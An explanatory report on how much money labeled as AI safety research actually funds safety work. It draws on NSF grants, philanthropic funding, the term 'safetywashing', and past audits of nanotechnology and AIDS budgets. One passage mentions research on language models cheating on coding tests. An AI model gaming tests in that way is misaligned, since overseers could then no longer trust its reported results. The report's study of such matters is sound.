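# How much funded AI safety research is relabeled capabilities or unrelated work, and how to measure it

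## What does it mean for AI safety research to be mislabeled?

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks that AI systems pose, from a self-driving car that misreads a road to a very capable system that escapes human control. Philanthropies, governments and AI companies fund it. Some of the work called safety research mainly makes AI more capable, and some has little bearing on AI's risks. It is hard to say how much of the money goes to such work, partly because people mean different things when they call a project mislabeled.

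A grant from 2023 shows the difficulty. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put $10.9 million that year into eleven projects on safe AI, including "Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems" at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley. Distributional shift means that a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from, which for an electricity grid might be a storm worse than any on record. *News featuring Ming Jin*, from Virginia Tech's Sanghani Center, describes three strands of work. The team will build controllers that anticipate change, partly through offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act from recorded data instead of live trial and error. It will also have several learning programs control the grid together, and stress-test the results against rare events. Ming Jin, the engineer who won the grant, wants systems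 not only to survive such events but to "flourish because of them".

A reviewer could fairly call this project AI safety, since it tries to stop learned controllers from failing when failure would be dangerous. Another could call it capabilities research, because software works better, in power grids and elsewhere, when it can adapt to surprises and coordinate with other software. A third might call it power engineering that helps prevent blackouts but is largely irrelevant to the dangers of advanced AI.

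Some terms help to keep these judgments apart. The safety label is the description of a grant, paper or program as AI safety research, whoever applies it. A portfolio is the set of grants or projects that a funder, program or company reports under one heading, such as NSF's eleven. Its safety content is the share, by projects or by money, whose main aim is to reduce risks from AI under a stated definition. The mislabeled share is the part of safety-labeled work that does not meet the definition, for whatever reason. Capabilities research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems better at tasks in general. Because safety research is defined by its aim and capabilities research by its effect, a project can be both, and people call such research dual-use.

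### Five ways a label and its content come apart

Of the five, only deliberate relabeling involves an intent to mislead. A researcher describes existing work in new terms to fit a funding priority, without changing the work. A researcher who actually changes subject to win the money has redirected the work, so the new label is accurate. Wording alone seldom exposes relabeling, because funders often dictate the wording. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals behind the power-grid grant, NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES" and to include a section headed "Safety Plan". NSF would return a proposal without that section unread. Every winner therefore used the vocabulary of safety, whether sincerely or opportunistically. NSF did try to screen for substance. It ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance,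 such as its accuracy on standard tasks. Nothing in the public descriptions of the grid project suggests that Jin or Javad Lavaei, Jin's partner at Berkeley, misdescribed it.

Honest disagreement about what helps can produce the same gap. The NSF's 2023 call counted robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resilience to rare extreme events as safety, but excluded work on securing systems against adversaries. In February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania brought the program's researchers together with others who study AI safety. The resulting *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats safety with respect to adversaries as one of three main kinds of safety, and one of the workshop's working groups was devoted to attacks and defenses. A proposal on jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, would have had trouble under the 2023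 call but would have fit the 2025 agenda.

Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave $5 million to the NSF program and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Yet according to the workshop report, most of the program's investigators came from control theory, from the study of software that runs physical machinery, or from formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. How much of this work someone considers mislabeled depends on whether they expect guarantees for robots and power grids to carry over to far more capable systems. People who disagree about that could still agree on every fact about every project, so an auditor has to state a definition before counting, and the count will depend on the definition chosen.

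A label can also be accurate at first and become inaccurate as the work changes. Arizona State University lists $750,000 for its part in another project of the same program, on safe reinforcement learning, running from October 2023 to September 2027. Over four years, a long time in this field, a team may discover that its method for limiting risk also raises test scores, and shift its work toward raising them. Nothing suggests that the Arizona State team has done so. But the university's public entry contains little more than a title, a sum, two dates and some automatically assigned topics, so it would look the same whether or not the work had changed. To detect such a change, an auditor would have to compare the papers a grant produced with the original proposal.

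Sometimes each project is described accurately, but the heading that groups them is too broad. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the "AI resilience" program of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that the program is finalizing more than $130 million in grants across biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people, but does not say how much goes to each. As Zaremba describes them, only model safety concerns the behavior of AI systems themselves. Biosecurity, for example, includes protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. The Foundation has misled nobody, but a journalist who reported the $130 million as funding for "AI safety research" would mislabel part of it.

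The last kind of gap comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "AI safety", which can mean making AI safe or using AI to make something else safe. Engineers train cameras to spot building workers without helmets, and police forces buy software that tries to predict where crimes will happen. Both are uses of AI for safety, and a keyword search for "AI" and "safety" will return them alongside papers on deceptive chatbots. Most such cases are easy to weed out. The power-grid grant is harder to classify because the learned controller is both the hazard and the remedy. Jin's own summary of the aim, "redefining what safety in power systems looks like", refers to the safety of the grid.

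### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Most published figures on AI safety give its share of all AI research. An auditor of safety funding needs to know what share of the research labeled as safety is actually safety research.

| | Projects with a safety label | Labeled projects that meet the definition | Safety-labeled share of all AI research | Safety content of labeled research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
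| Country A | 500 | 475 | 5% | 95% |
| Country B | 500 | 200 | 5% | 40% |
| Country C | 100 | 95 | 1% | 95% |

The usual measure, safety's share of all AI research, can't be used to calculate how much of the research labeled as safety is mislabeled, because the two rates have different denominators. For example, countries A and B could have the same safety share even if 5% of the labeled research is mislabeled in A and 60% in B. Country C could have a fifth of A's safety share and the same 5% mislabeling rate.

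Counting the projects that meet the definition of safety research, whatever their label, gives a better estimate of safety's share of all projects, but it doesn't show how much of the labeled work is safety research. If a perfect reader goes through 10,000 projects, 400 of them (4%) might meet the definition. If 500 projects carry the label, anywhere from 0 to 400 of those could be safety research, since some genuine safety work may go by other names. The share of labeled projects that are safety research could then be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and finding it requires reading the 500 labeled projects.

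A recent count shows the limits of the first rate. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had language models sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to nearly 1,300. They define safety fairly narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on robustness and uncertainty in narrow or already deployed models goes into a separate class outside safety, which would most likely include papers from the power-grid project. The growth is large enough that much of it must reflect new work. But the models classified papers by how researchers described them, so if researchers began to describe old work in the language of alignment, the measured share would rise just as it would with real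 growth.

### The word "safetywashing"

People who suspect mislabeling often call it safetywashing. Adam Scholl proposed the term in 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl argued that as the field drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as more helpful than they were. At least one reader remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl may have popularized it rather than coined it.

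*Beware safety-washing*, a post drafted before its author noticed Scholl's, focuses on companies. It defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. A company might choose whichever idea of safety suits it, or say "safety" when it means that a chatbot avoids bias and hateful language. It might also build a safety team, show it to the press and give it little power. According to the post, safety-washing makes terms lose their meaning, leads people to work for or fund projects they would otherwise avoid, and makes the public feel safer than it should. It also gives companies less reason to do demanding safety work, since they can get the credit with little effort.

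In 2024, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave the word "safetywashing" a technical sense. They applied it to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, that developers present as measures of safety although the scores closely track general capability. A company can improve its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model. Whether a benchmark fits this definition depends on that correlation, regardless of anyone's motives.

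People still disagree about whether the older sense requires intent. The question came up in a forum argument over Anthropic's Fellows program, which supports researchers who work with mentors on safety projects, after someone counted how many of its papers were about safety. One participant argued that intent is part of the meaning, and that accidental safetywashing makes about as much sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another thought this was plainly wrong because most greenwashing, and most safetywashing, happens without any conscious scheme. Scholl's original post gives some support to both views. Scholl treats deception as typical of the most central cases of greenwashing, but also grants that some of the hotel signs urging guests to reuse their towels come from people who sincerely care.

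The reading that does not require intent is more practical for measurement, because an auditor can compare a project with a definition but will rarely have good evidence of what the applicant privately believed. However, "safetywashing" sounds like an accusation even when the speaker intends none. Four of the five mismatches above involve no deceit, so a count of mislabeled projects does not by itself show whether anyone was dishonest.

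### Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

The largest sums that funders have disclosed come from philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals combine technical safety research with security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), so the research portion is smaller by an unstated amount. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. An auditor would have to decide whether funding Epoch AI counts as funding safety research. Other philanthropic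 funding includes the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for AI resilience and grants from smaller funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences.

Government programs look small by comparison. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with Canadian, industry and philanthropic partners, offers researchers up to £1 million each. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at about £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. NSF planned to spend $20 million on its program over two years. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure. Their spending could rival all of the funding above, but outsiders cannot tell without published accounts.

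The disclosed commitments for 2026 thus total more than $1.1 billion. Most of this comes from a single philanthropy, and an unknown part is for things other than research. Adding up funders' totals can also count the same money twice, once in a donor's portfolio and again in a government's. For example, the NSF distributed Open Philanthropy's $5 million as grants, and £5.6 million of the British fund comes from OpenAI.

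## When funding fashions change, do researchers change their work or only its description?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much money in 2026 as it did in 2024. Researchers in neighboring fields who want some of it can redirect their work toward AI safety or relabel the work they already do. In earlier funding booms, researchers did both. Many moved to topics funders wanted, but mostly from related topics, and they tended to go back to their earlier topics when the grant ended. Rewording a project takes much less effort than changing its topic, and US scientists have done it within months when a phrase became risky to use.

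### Joining a bandwagon

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a boom in cancer research in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), using interviews with scientists, technicians, students and administrators, observation of university and company laboratories, and documents up to 1986. Until the mid-1970s, American cancer researchers studied hormones, chemicals, radiation, viruses and the immune system, and molecular biologists played a limited part. Over the next decade, much of the field turned to oncogenes, normal cell genes that somehow turn into cancer genes. Fujimura called this shift a bandwagon, defined as large numbers of people, laboratories and organizations committing their resources to one approach to a problem.

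Before 1983 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had no category for oncogenes in its database of funded projects. It listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. But NIH staff retrieved these figures by keyword, and the count would have risen in much the same way if scientists had merely added "oncogene" to their applications.

Fujimura's laboratory observations suggest that much of the change was real, partly because it had become easier to make. By 1980, molecular biologists had turned the techniques for cutting, joining and copying DNA into routine procedures. A manual of recipes came out in 1982. Suppliers sold the enzymes by mail order, and machines that built short stretches of DNA were on the market from 1981. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its DNA probes that a technician worked full-time making and sending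 them, until the laboratory gave its stocks to a national repository. A group trained in an older approach could therefore take up oncogene research without completely reorganizing.

Some groups also had reason to leave what they were doing. Critics had attacked tumor virologists because their work had done so little for human patients, since the viral genes they had found caused cancer only in cell cultures and laboratory animals. Oncogenes brought them closer to human disease. Institutions changed direction by replacing people. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the country's oldest and largest cancer center, moved from immunology to molecular biology when its new head, Paul Marks, replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists.

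But the theory was also broad enough to make relabeling easy. Its proponents claimed it could explain in molecular terms what others had found by studying chemicals, radiation, hormones, viruses and inheritance. In a 1983 review, J. Michael Bishop linked oncogenes to evolutionary biology and epidemiology as well. Someone in any of those fields could plausibly call their existing work relevant to oncogenes. Fujimura concluded that by 1984 researchers were joining primarily because it was a bandwagon. A count of projects under the new keyword would have included both researchers who had learned new methods and those who had only rewritten their introductions.

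Physicists also adapted to their funders. Laudel's *The art of getting funded* (2006) compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them depend on outside grants. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was. A companion paper, Laudel's *The 'Quality Myth'* (2006), reports interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian physicists. Laudel's *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023) sorted such responses into four groups: changing the funding environment, finding ways to acquire resources, using resources differently, and adapting the content of research. Redirection belongs in the last group, while relabeling fits better with acquiring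 resources because the research itself doesn't change.

Interviews can show why scientists adapt their work to funding, but they are a poor way to measure how many only pretend to. A scientist who changed subject for money may well remember doing it out of interest, and few would volunteer that a proposal described old work in new words. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) reviews evidence that researchers who compete for funding tend to fit their agendas to funders' programs and avoid risky projects. Fitting an agenda to a program could mean changing the research or only changing how it is described.

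The same doubt applied to the whole field of nanotechnology, which governments and universities said would merge physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. Schummer (2004), in *Multidisciplinarity, interdisciplinarity, and patterns of research collaboration in nanoscience and nanotechnology*, examined who wrote papers together. Many disciplines took part at about equal rank, but they collaborated surprisingly little. This suggests that nanotechnology was a set of older fields sharing the "nano" label.

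Others disagreed, partly because they measured something else. Porter and Youtie (2009) mapped nanotechnology papers by the subjects of the work they cited and found the field highly integrated. Both findings could be right, because a chemist can use a physicist's results without ever writing a paper with one. *Locating Nanotechnology Among the Disciplines* adds that nanotechnology draws on many disciplines, but so do many other sciences, with mathematics as the exception.

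Neither method can show whether people changed their work when the label arrived. A chemist who had studied very small particles for ten years could accurately start calling them nanoparticles. That is still relabeling, since the work is the same, but a funder who wanted research on very small particles got it. Relabeling becomes a problem when the funder wanted something narrower. For example, auditors later found projects about other things within US spending on the risks of nanotechnology.

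### What it costs to change topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. NIH lets scientists propose whatever they like, but it also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a topic that NIH has chosen. Myers studied how scientists responded to 453 of these requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. He compared each potential applicant's earlier publications with the text of the request. The harder it is to change topics, the more the applicants should be people who already worked on something similar.

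Scientists who responded to funders' requests for applications mostly already worked on something similar. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that more money attracted more applicants, but similarity mattered far more. Scientists at the 80th percentile of similarity to a request, whose work was closer to the topic than that of four-fifths of their colleagues, hardly responded. Being in the top percentile had roughly 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying.

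In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reported that getting a scientist to shift topic by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls this a qualitatively small difference. The figures imply raising a budget from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million. The published article's abstract has no such figure, only the phrase "a substantial amount of funding". The draft's number is best taken as a sign of scale, and it concerns biomedical scientists, who may need new animals, equipment and staff to change topic.

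Researchers who change topics also receive less recognition, which Ryan Hill and colleagues call the "pivot penalty". They measured how far a new paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that each cites, and found that impact falls as the distance grows. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the breadth of the data but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and thought the study underexplored the benefits of pivoting. If newcomers' papers take longer to find readers, part of the penalty is a delay, though that delay would still hurt a scientist facing a grant renewal in three years.

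Relabeling is attractive when changing topics is this hard. Suppose a call for safety proposals offers the same grant to a researcher who changes topic and to one who changes only the title. The first has to learn a new literature, retrain students and accept a few years of weaker papers, while the second spends a few days on the proposal. Unless reviewers can tell the two apart, the second gets the same money for less work, and the difference grows the further the researchers' existing work is from safety. Companies respond to the same incentive, as when Chinese firms relabeled ordinary expenses as research to qualify for tax breaks.

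Myers's results are also consistent with researchers neither changing their work nor misleadingly redescribing it, because a funding call attracts people whose research already fits it. For example, the NSF program on safe learning-enabled systems drew most of its investigators from fields that had dealt with safety long before the program existed. Such grants can have high safety content but low additionality, since much of the work might have gone ahead under another grant.

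It is uncertain how far these costs apply to AI. A group that trains language models to write better code can study how those models cheat on coding tests with the same chips, software and staff. Fujimura described a similar situation in cancer research once DNA methods had become standard. This overlap should make real redirection cheaper than in Myers's data, but it also makes redirection harder to recognize from outside, because a machine-learning group's purchases would look the same before and after, whereas a virologist who took up oncogenes had to buy different materials.

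### Researchers who do follow the money

There is good evidence that scientists change more than their vocabulary. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 recipients of British grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some held thematic grants, whose aims the funding agency had proposed, and others held grants for projects they had proposed themselves. They matched comparable researchers from the two groups and tracked the topics of their publications before, during and after the grant. Those with thematic grants shifted topics more. Yet recipients of both kinds tended to return toward their original interests after the grant ended, and thematic funding did not make recipients' research more diverse.

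Myers found something similar at NIH. Scientists who won targeted grants at first published work close to what NIH had requested, but the resemblance faded within a few years. That may be enough for a funder that wants a particular set of experiments, but one that hopes to build a lasting field of AI safety has more reason to worry, because the researchers it funds may later leave safety work.

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, obtained records of both successful and unsuccessful applicants to 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They compared these applicants with similar scientists who could have applied but did not. The applicants' research moved more toward the topic of the call, but winners and losers moved at a similar rate, so getting the money made no detectable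 difference.

One possible reason is that applying changes what scientists work on. A scientist who spends weeks on a proposal reads new papers, meets new collaborators and may pursue the idea with other funds after a rejection. Scientists may also apply when they are already moving toward a topic and would have continued without the call. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these explanations. Either way, a funder would overstate its additionality if it credited its grants with the whole difference between grantees' papers before and after funding.

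The Swedish result has a further problem, which would also affect studies of AI safety that used the same method. Mancuso and Broström measured the similarity between the call and applicants' publications with topic modeling, in which software infers a text's themes from the words that occur together. Scientists who picked up the funder's vocabulary while writing a proposal, and kept using it, would seem to have changed topic. Winners and losers would have had the same chance to pick it up. The scientists may have changed their research as well as their wording, but text similarity alone can't show that.

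Madsen and Nielsen's measure is harder to manipulate, because they grouped publications into topics by citations. Anyone can add a few fashionable references, but a paper's place in a citation network also depends on the literature it builds on and on who cites it later. Myers relied on the standard index terms of medical databases, which professional indexers, not the papers' authors, assigned in those years. Neither measure depends much on how researchers describe their own work, so at least some of the change the two studies found was probably real. However, Madsen and Nielsen measured only how far grantees moved from their earlier interests, not whether they moved toward the funder's topic. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* describes a larger comparison now under way, with over 10,000 grants from targeted programs and over 80,000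 from others in Switzerland, Norway and Denmark. Like the two earlier studies, it looks at each researcher's publications before and after the award.

Scientists also change direction for reasons unrelated to the label on the grant. For *Why researchers change direction*, Josie Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that their work often changed between the award of a grant and the resulting publications. Almost all of them mentioned luck, and several described failures that had led somewhere useful. Some had less choice, as when institutions moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19 during the pandemic. One interviewee compared funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and jeeps, which can explore. So a safety grant that ends in a paper on something else is weak evidence that the applicant relabeled anything, since the funder may have allowed exploration.

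Coburn concludes that funders who want to set the direction of research need to do more than offer money for a topic. They may have to tolerate failure, support collaboration and give researchers enough stability to take up something new. The experience of Fujimura's cancer researchers, who had manuals, probes and colleagues to learn from, seems consistent with this. If so, a safety funder that pays for shared tools and training should see more researchers change their work, and fewer just relabel it, than one that only announces a large sum.

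### New words for the same US grants

Relabeling is easiest to see when a phrase suddenly becomes risky to use, because scientists can change their wording much faster than their research programs. In November 2017, ten months after Donald Trump took office, NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported that "climate change" had become much less common in the titles and public summaries of new National Science Foundation grants. Scientists described switching to terms such as "environmental change" and "extreme weather". The count alone could not distinguish rewording from a real fall in climate research, but individual cases leave less doubt. That August, an official at a Department of Energy laboratory had asked Jennifer Bowen, an ecologist at Northeastern University, to remove "global warming" and "climate change" from the abstract of a proposal on salt marshes, but the marshes and the planned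 measurements stayed the same.

In 2025, during Trump's second term, NIH guidance ended or cut back some projects and changed only the wording of others. *Nature* reported in March that the agency had told staff to sort grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion. Staff were to cancel grants devoted entirely to such aims, negotiate the removal of those activities from grants that included some, and request a reworded version of projects that merely contained the language. Only researchers in the last group could keep all their work by changing how they described it. KFF Health News reported the same month that NIH officials had advised some scientists to remove references to mRNA vaccines from their applications. NSF staff screened grants for flagged keywords, which gave applicants an obvious reason to avoid those words.

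These scientists were hiding a label, while someone who wants AI safety money would be adding one, but both take advantage of the fact that a project's summary can differ from the work itself. Adding a fashionable label raises the mislabeled share, whereas hiding an unfashionable one leaves that share unchanged but makes a count of labeled projects too low, because it misses real work. AI safety research could be miscounted in both ways at once if philanthropies reward the word "safety" while government agencies avoid it.

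### Renamed institutes and "Super Intelligence"

Governments have already begun to avoid the word "safety". In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, so some of its work was new, but it kept testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Later that year it launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers. Someone who tracked British safety research by the word "safety" would have recorded a decline just as the institute began to fund more of it.

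The US government followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The mission changed more this time. The department wanted the center to serve as industry's main point of contact for testing, assess foreign AI systems and guard against what it considered burdensome regulation abroad. The center still tests models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. It has also published evaluations comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost and security. Some of this work is safety research under most definitions, and some is closer to trade policy. An auditor would need to know how the staff divided their time before and after June 2025 to measure how much the work changed.

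On September 29, 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. A new term does not by itself change anyone's research, but it could have a large effect on grant records. Researchers had mostly used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so it was a fairly good search term for work on extreme risks. If program officers now write it into the summary of every machine-learning grant, a search for it will also return projects on crop yields and medical scans.

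## What have audits of other labeled research and aid budgets found?

Auditors in several other fields have checked labeled budgets project by project. The closest precedent for AI safety is US research on the risks of nanotechnology, which was also a small safety budget inside a large program to advance a technology. Reviews of AIDS research and of foreign aid for climate change covered far more money. The share of projects that failed these audits ranged from under a fifth to about three-quarters, and much of that variation came from the auditors' different standards.

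### The risks of nanotechnology

The US government has coordinated its nanotechnology research since 2001 through the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). In fiscal year 2006, federal agencies spent about $1.3 billion on the field. The NNI reported that $37.7 million of this, or 3%, went to research on environmental, health and safety risks, such as whether inhaled nanoparticles are toxic. It counted only projects whose primary purpose was to understand and address the risks that nanotechnology itself poses.

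Senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to examine this research. Its auditors focused on five agencies that accounted for 96% of the money and reviewed all 119 projects that these agencies had reported as risk research, using documents such as abstracts and grant applications. Where a label looked doubtful, they discussed it with agency officials and changed their judgment if the agency could support its choice.

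GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) concludes that 22 of the 119 projects (18%) were not primarily about risk. They accounted for $6.5 million of the $37 million that the five agencies reported to the auditors, also 18%, which the summary rounds to "about 20 percent". NSF had funded 20 of the 22, or 30% of its projects labeled as risk research. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had funded the other two, while NIH, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had none.

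Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or to detect other hazards. NSF had counted work on water filters and on treating contaminated soil, and NIOSH had counted sensors for toxic gases in the workplace. *Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) had already found that federal money for environmental nanotechnology leaned toward beneficial uses. The term "AI safety" causes the same confusion because it can mean either making AI safe or using AI to make other things safe.

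GAO blamed the reporting system, which would mean that scientists had not relabeled their work. Until fiscal 2004, agencies sorted their nanotechnology work into nine "grand challenges", one of which covered environmental improvement. The categories that replaced them covered research on nanotechnology's risks but not its environmental uses. Many of the 22 projects had started under the old scheme, and program managers said they had filed them under risk because no other category fit better. Agencies also had no guidance on how to divide the money for a project that covered several topics. The White House budget office looked only at totals, so it was unlikely to notice a misclassified project.

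The auditors also found risk research that was missing from the official total. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no research budget of its own, had used operating funds for 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials, including studies of whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH's work on delivering drugs with nanoparticles also produced information about toxicity, but NIH counted the work in another category because its main purpose was medical.

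GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy give agencies better guidance on what to report as risk research. The office generally agreed with the findings but never issued the guidance, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

Reported spending on nanotechnology risk research grew from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. In its follow-up audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012), GAO reviewed 236 projects from seven agencies and found that 43, again 18%, were not clearly directed at risk. These projects accounted for $15.5 million of $91.4 million. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because GAOEXPLICITLY judged in 2008 that projects were not primarily about risk, but in 2012 it judged only that their purpose was unclear.

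NSF again had the most doubtful projects, 20 out of 49. Its officials told GAO that they had reported any project with some relevance to risk, which is a looser definition than the official one. FDA and NIOSH counted all of their relevant nanotechnology research, reasoning that it matched their missions. NIH searched by keyword and missed one small subproject because its description contained none of the keywords.

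Some of the unclear projects resemble dual-use research in AI. GAO could not tell how much several studies of nanotechnology-based drugs focused on safety and how much on effectiveness. The Department of Health and Human Services pointed out that the law requires evaluating safety and effectiveness in relation to each other. The written guidance did not address such cases.

Most of the growth between the audits was probably real. At the five agencies in the first audit, the spending that GAO accepted as risk research rose from $30.5 million to about $72 million. That increase is not adjusted for inflation and includes some temporary stimulus money at NIH. NSF's growth looks weaker, because $3.6 million of the $6 million rise in its reported total was in projects that GAO questioned.

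### A stricter count of the same research

A private group used a stricter test and arrived at a much lower figure for 2006. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, based at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, graded 246 projects that the NNI had listed in a strategy document on risk research. Its chief science advisor, Andrew Maynard, presented the results to Congress. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008) reports that only 62 of the projects (25%) were highly relevant to risk. Those 62 received an estimated $12.8 million, compared with the $68 million that the NNI document gave for the whole list.

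Maynard's group read published abstracts and sorted the projects into four grades:

- **High:** The project, or most of it, explicitly studies the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology.
- **Substantial:** The project is about applications or basic science but has substantial and explicit relevance to those implications.
- **Some:** The project is about applications or basic science and may also yield useful data on hazards, as a study of a new therapy might.
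- **Marginal:** The project is basic or applied research that informs the understanding of risk only slightly.

Adding the second grade to the first more than doubles the total, to $28.9 million, so an auditor could report either figure from the same readings of the abstracts.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* compares the $13 million with the government's $37.7 million. The 246 projects are a different set from the 119 that GAO had reviewed, so the gap doesn't show that two-thirds of the official risk budget was mislabeled. But the stricter test clearly mattered, since GAO accepted 46 NSF projects worth $14.7 million, while Maynard's top grade includes only 12, worth about $1.6 million.

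Maynard told Congress that the NNI was right to include every project on its list, since each had some relevance, but that its $68 million total was misleading because it had not published a relevance grade or a funding amount for each project. One project that he graded marginal, the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, had estimated annual funding of $28.6 million, almost as much as all the highly and substantially relevant projects combined. Readers of the NNI document could not tell how much of the laboratory's budget was in the total.

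The stricter inventory has weak points too. It lists no funding amount for 16 of the 62 highly relevant projects, some of which may not have received money in 2006. The second-largest amount listed for a highly relevant project, $948,159, is for a program on "border asthma" at universities in Texas and New Mexico. Rating it highly relevant may be defensible, because the group included research that applied to nanoparticles from any source, but another reader could easily have disagreed. The group's larger inventory, which went beyond the NNI's list, included $20.4 million of highly relevant research. So the government had also overlooked several million dollars of research that met even the strict definition.

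### AIDS research at NIH

NIH reviewed a much larger labeled budget, its funding for AIDS research. Kaiser's *What does a disease deserve* (2015) recounts that NIH and Congress reached an understanding in the early 1990s that roughly 10% of the agency's budget would go to AIDS, which came to about $3 billion a year by 2015. Each NIH institute had to spend its AIDS allocation on AIDS. Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* (2015) reports that this requirement led some institutes to stretch the definition of HIV research and others to relax their standards. Any funder whose budget grows faster than its supply of good projects could be tempted to do the same.

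Activists were among the first to review NIH's AIDS research portfolio. For Treatment Action Group's *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), they read abstracts from an $800 million program that included 2,625 outside grants and contracts, looking for changes that would speed up a cure. NIH then commissioned its own evaluation, led by Arnold Levine of Princeton University. In February 1995 it appointed more than 100 outside experts, including scientists, drug company representatives and members of the HIV community. Six panels examined different areas of the program, which had grown to $1.4 billion.

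The Levine report, released in March 1996, reviewed NIH's AIDS research program. According to NIH's summary (1996), it recommended bringing in new investigators, putting more emphasis on vaccines, doing more research on the human immune system, streamlining the program and eliminating inadequate parts of it. *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One*, by Spencer Cox, an activist who served on the clinical trials panel, describes that panel's plan to combine the networks. The report is a precedent for having outsiders examine a whole portfolio, but NIH's summary doesn't give the share of grants that had too little to do with AIDS.

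In August 2015 NIH announced that its new priorities for AIDS money were preventing infections, improving treatments, finding a cure, and dealing with the illnesses that accompany HIV. Its Office of AIDS Research and a small panel of scientific staff from the institutes then reviewed the projects due to compete for renewal in fiscal 2016. The guidelines they used drew on an earlier report by an advisory working group and on comments from scientists and community groups.

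*Update on the Office of AIDS Research* (Eisinger, 2015) sets out the criteria for grading projects. High-priority work included vaccines, treatments and basic research on how HIV spreads and causes disease. Medium-priority projects had HIV as a meaningful component, for example by including people with HIV in a broader study. Low-priority projects included malaria or tuberculosis studies with no HIV component, general immunology, and behavioral research that merely mentioned HIV as potentially relevant. The grades determined whether a project should receive AIDS money and did not measure its scientific merit.

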